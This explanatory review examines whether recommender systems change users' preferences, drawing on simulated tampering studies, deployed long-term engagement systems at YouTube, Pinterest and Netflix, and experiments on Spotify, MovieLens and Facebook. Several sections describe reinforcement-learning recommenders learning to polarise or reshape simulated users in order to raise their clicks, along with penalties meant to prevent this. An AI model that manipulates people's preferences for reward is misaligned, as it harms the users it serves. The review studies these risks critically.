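*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines Russell's worry in causal terms. It starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics. A model of the process therefore needs a hidden variable, $\theta$, for the opinions and interests behind a user's clicks.

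They draw this as a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows connect decisions to the things they affect and finally to rewards. An intended route leads from a recommendation to the recorded response and then to the reward. Another runs through the user:

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

Here the recommendation $A_x$ changes the user's interests $\theta$, the changed interests affect the later record of clicks $S$, and the record determines the reward $R$.

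Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can affect $\theta$ in a way that raises its expected reward. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would make after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The comparison matters because a recommender may change people without having learned to do so for reward.

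To show that exploitation is possible, they simulated sequences of 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking left-wing posts and a 0.1 chance of clicking the others. Each post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a chance of 0.75.

The trained recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of a run, it mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leaning. It then switched to right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. Centrists, whom opposing posts did not polarise, got posts that suited them.

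A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. For the strongly left-wing user, each right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so seven of them reduce the total by 2.1. If they push the user to the limit, the 15 posts in the second half gain up to 0.35 expected clicks each, or 5.25 in total. Training repeatedly converged on this tampering strategy, although a much simpler policy got a similar number of clicks. That policy recommended at random for the first third of the run and then kept to the source that had done best.

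Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule for polarisation on a field study of social media users, but simplified it heavily. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to converge on the best policy, unlike the deep-learning versions that large platforms would need. The simulation therefore shows what the best policy looks like when annoying partisans makes them more partisan, but not that a production system would find such a policy or that real users respond this way.

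In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), which was inspired by an earlier version of this work, Sparr rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs. Manipulation was therefore the designer's goal rather than a means the recommenders learned in training. Sparr states that the thesis does not prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current systems.

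### Estimating a shift before it happens

Russell also co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with Micah Carroll and two others. The paper proposes that companies predict how a recommender would change its users before deploying it, and penalise changes they have no reason to trust.

The method represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x_t$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, $x_t \cdot u_t$. Users see a set of items and tend to choose the ones they value more.

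A platform observes users' choices but not their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from records of what users saw and chose. Training adjusts those estimates until they predict the next choice well. To forecast how a user's preferences would develop under a new recommender, the researchers let the recommender pick a set of items, simulated the user's choice, added that choice to the history and repeated the process. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but in the experiments it still worked reasonably well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

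The next step is to decide which shifts deserve suspicion. The paper compares a user's forecast preferences with "safe" ones:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The items $x_t$ are those the user chooses under the new recommender. If an item is worth 0.9 to the person the user has become and 0.2 to the person they would otherwise have been, it adds 0.7 to the distance. A change of taste adds nothing if the chosen items are equally valuable under both sets of preferences.

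Carroll and colleagues used two versions of the safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the preferences the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random, which they call natural. Whether a natural shift is a fair moral baseline is a separate question. They then trained recommenders to maximise engagement plus the value of the chosen items by both safe standards:

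$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much the safe standards count, and the researchers weighted all three terms equally in their experiments. The table below gives the totals for what they call oracle training and evaluation, in which both use the simulated users' true preferences.

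| Value of the chosen items by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, was slightly negative. The penalty raised that value to 6.21 and cut engagement to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, and a company would notice it. Compared with the myopic recommender, the loss is only about 8%.

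The penalised recommender's good results by the safe standards are unsurprising, because those standards were part of its training objective. Carroll and colleagues set the method a harder test by repeating the training and evaluation with the learned user model, as if the users' true preferences were unknown. The model's estimates ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, as the true preferences did, but understated the harm. For the long-horizon recommender in the table, the estimated value was 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. A company relying on these estimates would have picked the safer system but thought the other one fairly harmless.

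The researchers built the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. Simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement from users who have acquired those preferences. The simulation assumes both effects and tests whether a system can learn to exploit them, and whether a penalty can prevent this.

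The study's recommenders interacted only with simulated users, and the paper stated in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless reported that the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

### Making a prediction come true

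Some companies sell their predictions about people as well as acting on them. Accuracy is the objective when predictions are the product, so predictable users increase profit more directly than they do for a company that wants clicks. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyses a strategy in which a platform predicts what users will do and then pushes them towards the predicted behaviour.

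Their fictitious example is a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers will use its app while driving. To use invented figures, suppose a group of drivers would average 20 minutes a week, but the model predicts 30. The platform sends the drivers more notifications until they average 30, and the insurer compares the forecasts with what happened and concludes that the model is excellent.

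Statisticians usually divide a model's expected squared error into random noise, the square of its systematic error (its bias) and the variance that comes from training on limited data. Shmueli and Tafti show that pushing users' behaviour changes this to

$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 + (\text{effect} + \text{bias})^2 + \text{variance}$$

Here $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ is the noise that remains after the intervention, and the bias is average behaviour without the intervention minus the average prediction. For the drivers, the bias is 20 − 30 = −10, which adds 100 to the error. An intervention with an effect of +10 removes that error. The platform can also reduce the noise by making drivers behave more alike. Neither change improves the model, so its forecasts will still be wrong for drivers the platform leaves alone.

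The insurer's own A/B tests would probably miss the scheme. They assign drivers to groups at random, which spreads the drivers the platform has influenced across both groups, so the influence cancels out in the comparison. Shmueli and Tafti say they aim to provide notation for studying such strategies, not evidence that platforms use them.

### Extreme posts may just get more clicks

In the 2021 forum debate, a commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler account of what Russell described. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. This may make them more extreme and more likely to click on it. This account predicts the same feeds and the same users as Russell's, but the change in users is not a reason training favoured those posts.

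zdgroff also doubted that today's systems could profit from changing people. Changing someone's behaviour is hard, so any gain in predictability would be small compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they would click now. Another participant, nora, replied that if preferences are malleable and the algorithms are good enough to detect it, the pressure towards changing them is strong. That is correct as a conditional, but it leaves open whether current systems are good enough.

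Part of the debate was about whether algorithms change users "intentionally". SamClarke, another participant, thought this was irrelevant, because Russell's argument requires only that changing users be a good way to score well in training. reallyeli then avoided the word by asking whether training would still select a system that shows extreme content if that content did *not* make people more predictable, and guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

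This is essentially the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation. A feed full of extreme posts is no evidence for Russell's account if users already click those posts more than anything else, because a myopic system would show them too. A better test would use items like B in the ten-round example, which get fewer clicks now but change users in a way that brings more later. reallyeli proposed such an experiment, in which the algorithm can recommend either a popular item or a less popular one that polarises the people who click it.

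A system might choose the less popular item for reasons other than changing its users. Recommenders give up some clicks to find out what users like, or to avoid clickbait that makes people leave. An experimenter would therefore have to show both that the item changes users and that the system stops recommending it when the change no longer increases engagement. zdgroff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender, keeping another group away from it, and comparing how predictable the two groups are in the same environment. That could show that the recommender had changed people, but not that training had selected for the change.

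A system that optimises only for immediate clicks can also learn to raise them through tricks of presentation. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) recorded how simulated users scored each item on its own before seeing any recommendations, then tracked how often those users clicked their initial favourites. Algorithms that arranged whole lists got more clicks than those that scored items separately, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. One method exploited users' tendency to choose an item when a similar but worse one appears beside it.

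Systems that used recent history to make a series of recommendations shifted the simulated users' preferences more. Algorithms also became more manipulative when they were trained on records from a more manipulative recommender. But Zhu and colleagues define manipulation broadly enough to include a recommender that helped people discover things they came to love, since it would also lower the share of clicks on their initial favourites.

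### What deployed systems train for

Several large platforms do train for long-term value, although usually over days or through indirect measures. YouTube has gone further than most. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a reinforcement-learning system that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, and then on its home page and in Shorts. It ranks each video by

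$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

where $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$ are the probabilities that the user, on reaching the video in the list, clicks it or abandons the list. The lift is the predicted future reward if the user clicks the video minus the predicted future reward if the user leaves. Suppose one video has a click probability of 0.3, a leaving probability of 0.1 and a lift of 2. It scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Another has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a lift of 3, so it scores about 0.67 × 3 = 2. The less clickable video ranks higher because of what the system expects to follow, just as B beat A.

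YouTube's reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, not clicks. Wu and colleagues train the system continuously on users' activity from the past few days, so a change in taste that raises the reward only months later is unlikely to influence the system directly. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a better model of how people move down a list added 0.66%. An earlier YouTube recommender, from 2019, also used reinforcement learning, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it controlled only which videos entered the ranking process, not the final page.

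Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has tested reinforcement learning that optimises for the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the method raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% in a trial on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a reinforcement-learning policy with one that optimises only for the next step, in a test on a video platform with 40 million users. The reinforcement-learning policy raised views of at least ten seconds by 15.81%, but it optimised only for the current session.

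Training directly on whether people return is difficult. At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, return visits are infrequent and come late, and it is hard to tell which earlier recommendation led to them, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning is often computationally demanding and unstable in production. Both problems weaken the premise that training can find slow changes in people, since those changes produce the weakest signal.

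Many companies therefore reward their recommenders for early signs of long-term engagement. Wang and colleagues studied what Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day a week did just before becoming active on three or more days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% made this change. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted it better than skimming many topics did. Pinterest now rewards its recommenders for leading to such behaviour, and one group of rewards covers users who take up new uses of the service. This comes close to rewarding changes in users, at least in their behaviour. The analysis is correlational, so people who were about to become keener on Pinterest may have saved more images first.

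*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest test in which the ranking was trained on whether people came back to images they had saved. Clicks on saved images that people revisited rose by roughly 1 to 1.4% over two months, with about 12 million users in each group. At Netflix, *GenRec* (2026) gives extra weight to viewing that tends to precede a return to the service or wider exploration of the catalogue, and leaves fuller reinforcement learning for later. *LIGE-GR* (2026) describes seven-day experiments on Instagram Reels with a system that ranks whole lists and includes an estimate of future value.

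*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender explicitly intended to form habits. It combines the chance of a brief listen with "stickiness", a prediction of how strong a listening habit the user will form with the item. Its designers expected recommendations to increase satisfaction mainly by creating such habits. The system therefore chooses items partly for their expected effect on the user's later behaviour, which is the kind of planning that Russell's argument requires. However, a habit need not involve a change of taste, and a listener may be grateful for a podcast to play every Monday.

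A limited form of the incentive therefore exists in deployed systems, but the evidence does not show that they exploit it. Higher retention or watch time could result from a recommender changing its users or from better matching. The demonstrations of tampering described above all used simulated users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that theirs reveals little about how tampering would appear on a real platform.

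### Removing the incentive

Making a recommender myopic removes the reward for changing users, unless an outer loop restores it. In the ten-round example, a myopic recommender chooses A every time. But feedback loops can still change users by accident, and a myopic system gives up beneficial investments along with harmful ones. If B is the series of guitar lessons, the user never gets past the first lesson. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which one model represents users' interests without planning long-term, while models that do plan long-term represent other parties, such as creators.

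Krueger and colleagues tried to block the outer loop with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes its users easier to predict, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the first. The method failed in the news simulation but worked well in the two small tests, though some cooperation remained in small populations.

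Path-specific objectives let a system plan for the long term but count only some of the effects of its actions. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt developed this approach in 2022, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe it as using causal reasoning to limit a system's ability to find opportunities for manipulation. In the ten-round example, the system could receive credit for all clicks except those that happen only because it changed the user. B would then count as 0.4 in every round, for a total of 4.0, so even a long-horizon recommender would choose A.

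To remove the reward for changing users, engineers have to know what a user would have clicked without the system's influence. They can estimate this with a fixed model of the user's earlier preferences, but the model goes out of date. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, but their feed keeps offering little of it because the old model predicts that they won't click. Removing the reward for changing users is different from rewarding the system for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues prefer removing the reward, since a recommender shouldn't prevent people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

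A penalty such as Carroll and colleagues' reduces the incentive to change users but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose for simplicity that the click probabilities serve as values and that the user's natural preferences would have stayed at their initial level. With equal weights on all three terms, B scores 7.5 + 4 + 4 = 15.5 and A scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, so the penalised recommender still chooses B. It switches to A only if the combined weight on the two safe standards rises from 2 to above 2.5. A company would have to choose that weight with only estimates of the preferences involved, and the same weight would rule out the guitar lessons as well as the conspiracy channel.

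## Do recommendations change what people like, buy and watch?

The tampering studies used simulated users, but researchers have also tested recommendations on real shoppers, viewers and listeners. Most of these tests record only what people chose, so researchers can rarely tell whether a recommendation made an item easier to find, informed the user about it, catered to a passing mood or habit, or changed the user's taste.

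### How much choice recommendations cause

The number of clicks on recommendations overstates their effect. Someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon may click a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call this a convenience click. To estimate how common such clicks are, they used browsing records that 2.1 million Bing toolbar users had agreed to share. Over nine months these people made 23 million visits to Amazon product pages, about 30% of them through recommendations.

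Their method relies on sudden jumps in a product's traffic, such as when a book's author appears on television. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day 1,000 extra people visit, and the recommendations get 30 extra clicks. If searches for the recommended books and direct visits to their pages stay level, the newcomers probably weren't already looking for those books, so the recommendations caused the extra clicks. The causal click rate is then 30 / 1,000 = 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, or a quarter.

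Sharma and colleagues found more than 4,000 products with jumps of this kind and again estimated a rate of about 3%. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. The true share could be higher, because the calculation applies the 3% rate to all ordinary visitors, including those who would have found the recommended product anyway.

People who arrive after a burst of publicity may behave differently from ordinary shoppers, so the figure might not hold for Amazon as a whole. But Sharma and colleagues point to a field experiment with a similar result. In 2012 a Latin American shopping site randomly showed recommendations to some of its users and withheld them from others, in a month-long test of 600,000 people. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%. Both studies measured page visits, so neither can show whether a recommendation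 helped shoppers find a product or taught them something about it, and neither can detect a change in taste.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much people would watch on Netflix if it used a simpler recommender. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix. They fitted a statistical model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal to a user depends on what the user has watched before and increases when the home page recommends it. They then changed the recommendations in the model and calculated what users would do.

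| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

The measure of concentration rises when fewer titles account for most of the viewing. Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. By this estimate, 84% of engagement would remain if recommendations were random, partly because people could still search for titles and continue series they have started.

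Nobody ran Netflix on these simpler systems, but the researchers checked the model with a five-week randomised experiment. Each of eight groups of about a million users saw more recommendations from one category, such as series rather than films. The model's predictions of how this would change what people watched had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. That is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes in the mix of titles, but a home page of random titles would be a much bigger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because users would trust the recommendations less over time. However, they used an untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may exaggerate the 4% gap.

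They also asked why users are so much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is without the recommendation. In an invented example that roughly fits their results, an average user has 1 chance in 1,000 of watching a title without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 with one, while the users Netflix picks for the recommendation have 30 in 1,000. Of the difference of 29, 15 arises because these users were already more likely to watch the title (51.3% in the paper), 2 is the effect a recommendation has on an average user (6.8%), and 12 is the extra response of well-chosen users (41.9%). Matching titles to users therefore matters far more than exposure alone, and it helps moderately popular titles most.

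This split treats users' tastes as given. The model infers them from viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped produce. If someone came to love crime dramas because Netflix kept recommending them, the result would appear in the model as a taste Netflix had correctly identified. Zielnicki and colleagues measure only engagement and variety, and make no precise claim about how much users benefit.

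### Narrower listening

Personalisation can also affect the variety of what people choose. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each user's home page had a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". Roughly half saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country, while the others saw podcasts picked by a neural network that also used their music listening.

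The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts, about 10 per 100 users instead of 8. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, not from each listener playing more. Among those who played any, listening was 11.5% less varied by category in the personalised group. Part of that gap could arise because personalisation drew in people with narrower interests, so Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system. They found that these people's listening narrowed too. Listeners in the personalised group also differed more from one another in the categories they chose.

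This is the reverse of the "diversity paradox", in which recommenders broaden each person's consumption but concentrate the population's. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly because they counted categories, whereas earlier studies usually counted sales of individual items. But the personalised group also spread its plays more evenly across individual podcasts, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. The result also depends on the comparison group, which received lists of popular podcasts that concentrate listening on a few titles.

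The personalised group also played 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search and the user's library. This listening was slightly less varied too. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast in the row and went back to it. Spotify hid the row as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so users had to find the next episode elsewhere in the app.

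If the recommendations had created new tastes, the differences between the groups should have lasted. Holtz and colleagues tracked listening for another eleven weeks and found that the differences quickly shrank, and in some cases disappeared. This is some evidence against a lasting change, but the follow-up was a weak test. Spotify took the row down briefly after the experiment and then gave the personalised version to everyone in late May, so the groups had been offered different recommendations for only a few weeks. The new row was also lower on the page, so both groups saw far fewer podcasts, and there was less listening in which a difference could show.

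### Finding a film and learning about it

Unlike these studies, an experiment by Aridor and colleagues asked people what they knew about an item before they chose it. It ran on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. Within each group, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one to appear only in a survey and one to do neither. The survey showed a film's title and poster and asked users what rating they expected to give it and how certain they were. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

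The table gives the share of films that users watched, for groups in which the user had seen at least one film from the survey or the recommendations.

| How the researchers counted viewing | Neither | Survey only | Eligible for recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter: evidence that the viewing was recent | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Looser: any new rating | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

By the stricter count, mentioning a film in the survey adds 0.2 percentage points and recommending it adds another 1.8. By the looser count, the two effects are nearly equal, at 1.1 and 1.3 points. The stricter count is more convincing because the survey may prompt people to rate films they watched years ago.

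Some of the extra effect of recommending a film may come from convenience or from users seeing it displayed more often, rather than from information. Recommended films appeared in the top row of the home page, where users could click through to a trailer and synopsis, while the survey offered no such link. Recommendation made users 4.5 percentage points more likely to open a film's details page, from a base of 1.2%, while the survey had no effect on how likely they were to open it.

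The survey answers are better evidence that recommendations inform people. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. On average, a recommendation didn't change how certain users were or how far their expected rating was from the site's prediction. But when users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the prediction. These tests probably understate the effect, because people whom a recommendation persuaded to watch a film dropped out of the later survey. The revised paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), reports that beliefs drove viewing particularly among less experienced consumers.

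Learning can also look like a change in taste. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. So a viewer who tries one Korean thriller on a recommendation may then watch five more because she now knows what to expect, even though her taste hasn't changed.

Better information can serve the user. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) tested this in a large online experiment. When consumers agreed on which products were better, ratings led more of them to the right product. When tastes differed, ratings didn't make consumers better off, but algorithmic recommendations did.

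### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Gediminas Adomavicius, an information systems researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues tested whether a predicted rating affects how people judge a programme they have just watched. They reported three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). The slides *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems* describe the first. Participants rated 105 television shows, as if to teach the system their tastes, and then all watched the same episode of one show. The system gave them a predicted rating of either 4.5 or 1.5 stars, which the researchers had made up. After watching, participants gave their own rating.

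Participants' ratings moved towards the prediction, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Across the experiments, the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable the system seemed, so participants were not just echoing the number shown. A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), put the effect at about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken from the prediction. At that rate, ratings would differ by about one star between predictions of 1.5 and 4.5 stars.

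The result has held up for films, songs and jokes, and for real predictions that the researchers adjusted up or down. Most of these replications come from the same group, but other researchers had already found a similar effect in 2003, when people rated films they had seen before. Average ratings from other users bias people about as much as personalised predictions do, and showing both has no more effect than showing one.

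Adomavicius and colleagues also tested whether predicted ratings affect what people will pay. Participants saw a predicted star rating for each digital song, which the researchers had sometimes shifted, and then named the price they would pay, from 0 to 99 cents. Each extra star raised that price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample first.

*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* compared several ways of presenting predicted ratings and found that graphics biased people less than numbers, but no design removed the bias. When participants instead saw a list of recommended items without predicted ratings, Adomavicius and colleagues detected no effect on how participants later rated the items. This limits what the experiments can show about social media feeds, which usually rank items without displaying a predicted rating.

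### Is a changed rating a changed preference?

Viewers may rate a programme higher without having enjoyed it more. Someone who sees a prediction of 4.5 may decide that a decent episode gets four stars and adjust their rating to match. The song experiment suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because participants saw stars but answered in cents, with their own money at stake.

They may still have treated the prediction as advice. Someone who can't decide whether a song is worth 30 cents or 50 might reasonably rely on a system that seems to know their taste, which would also explain why perceived reliability matters. In that case they were using the prediction as information, though it was misleading if the researchers had altered it. Alternatively, a high prediction may put viewers in a receptive mood, so that they notice the good jokes and actually enjoy the episode more.

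In the experiments, displaying a prediction changed people's stated preferences and the prices they would pay, at least for the moment. These effects would be preference shifts in the strict sense only if they still affected choices weeks later, without a prediction displayed. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has examined whether the bias lasts even a day.

Even if a prediction sways a user's rating only momentarily, it can make the recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4. If ratings shift by 0.35 stars for each star of difference between the prediction and the user's own opinion, the user gives the film 3.35, and the system records an error of 0.65 instead of 1.

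### Leaving a category of books

If recommenders shape taste over years, people may find it harder to move on from what they used to like. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure called barrier to exit, which is meant to approximate how much effort users must make before a system detects that their preferences have changed. They demonstrated it on MovieLens, and Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

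The calculation starts with a score for a user's interest in a category, such as thrillers, in each period:

$$c_t = \sum_j m_j \times r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the user's star rating of book $j$, and $m_j$ is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. A user's normal range for the category is the average of recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. Rystrøm counts a change of preference when the score goes above this range and later falls below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller score rises above the range, passes through 5, 4 and 3 within it, and then drops below it, the barrier is 12. If the only score within the range were 4, the barrier would be 4.

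Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over twenty years, after adjusting for how many books people rated. The trend is statistically very clear, but it is not good evidence that Amazon's recommender trapped readers. The data don't include what Amazon recommended, and there is no comparison with a bookshop without a recommender. Because the barrier is a sum of ratings, it would also rise if readers started giving higher ratings. Rystrøm adds that Amazon's system probably learns mostly from browsing and purchases, and says the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

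The measure also leaves out the most informative readers. It is undefined for anyone who goes straight from above the range to below it, which is the easiest kind of exit, and for anyone who never leaves a category. The final analysis covers 50,626 unusually active reviewers out of roughly 15 million people who had rated books.

A 2014 MovieLens study by Nguyen and others, cited by Rystrøm, shows why a comparison group matters. It found that the films users encountered became slightly less varied over time, but that the narrowing was smaller among users who followed the recommendations than among those who did not. Without that comparison, the recommender would have seemed to cause the narrowing. The comparison isn't conclusive, because users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and the study left out those who followed them only some of the time.

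### Taste after the recommender is gone

None of these studies followed people's tastes for months after taking the recommender away. The Spotify follow-up came closest, but only until everyone received the personalised row. In the Chinese experiment with celebrity sleep reminders, researchers tracked users for eight weeks after the campaign, but the recommender kept adapting to them, so a lasting change in their viewing could reflect a lasting change in their feeds.

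A better experiment would randomly give new users personalised recommendations or a list of popular titles for perhaps six months, then give everyone the same list. Over the following months, researchers would repeatedly offer both groups the same choices, with full descriptions and no predicted ratings. They would also ask what people expected of each option, as the MovieLens survey did, to separate taste from knowledge. If one group still chose more crime dramas after three months, and its members knew no more about them than the other group did, a change in taste would be the likely explanation.

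*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes public what users expected of films before watching them, the ratings they gave and a full log of the recommendations they saw. It doesn't include a period without recommendations, which would be expensive to run on a commercial service. If Netflix's own estimates are right, replacing its recommender with a list of popular titles would cut engagement by 12% for as long as the experiment ran.

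## Do ranked feeds change political views?

Researchers who study political feeds usually survey people's opinions as well as recording their clicks. Few of the experiments on shops and streaming services included such surveys. The best-known political experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram around the November 2020 US presidential election. Seventeen academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms.

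### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either keep the normal algorithmic feed or switch to a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants filled in up to five surveys.

The table shows how the Facebook feed changed. The figures come from the team's own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), and from *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). In the first three rows, the chronological share is calculated from the percentage change the team reported.

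| Share of the Facebook feed | Algorithmic | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

People switched to the chronological feed also used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time per day than the average US user, compared with 73% more for those who kept the algorithmic feed, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). According to Iyer, some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where other algorithms chose what they saw.

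After three months, Guess and colleagues' surveys found no significant difference between the groups in political knowledge, disagreement over policy issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). Political news in those feeds fell by more than half, and those users knew less about the news, but their attitudes did not measurably change.

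The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), tested the theory of the filter bubble, in which a feed mostly shows users content they agree with and so hardens their views. The median Facebook user got half of their content from like-minded sources and 15% from the other side, though only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Content from sources with no clear leaning mostly replaced it, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably.

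Researchers disagree about how much ranking separates liberals and conservatives on Facebook. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and others compared the political news that 208 million US users could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less at each step, which the researchers attributed partly to the algorithm. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), replied that the evidence suggests ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall.

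The research team suggested several reasons why attitudes stayed the same. Three months may be too short to undo years of use, and people also get political information elsewhere. Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so they often passed on posts that the algorithm had shown them.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

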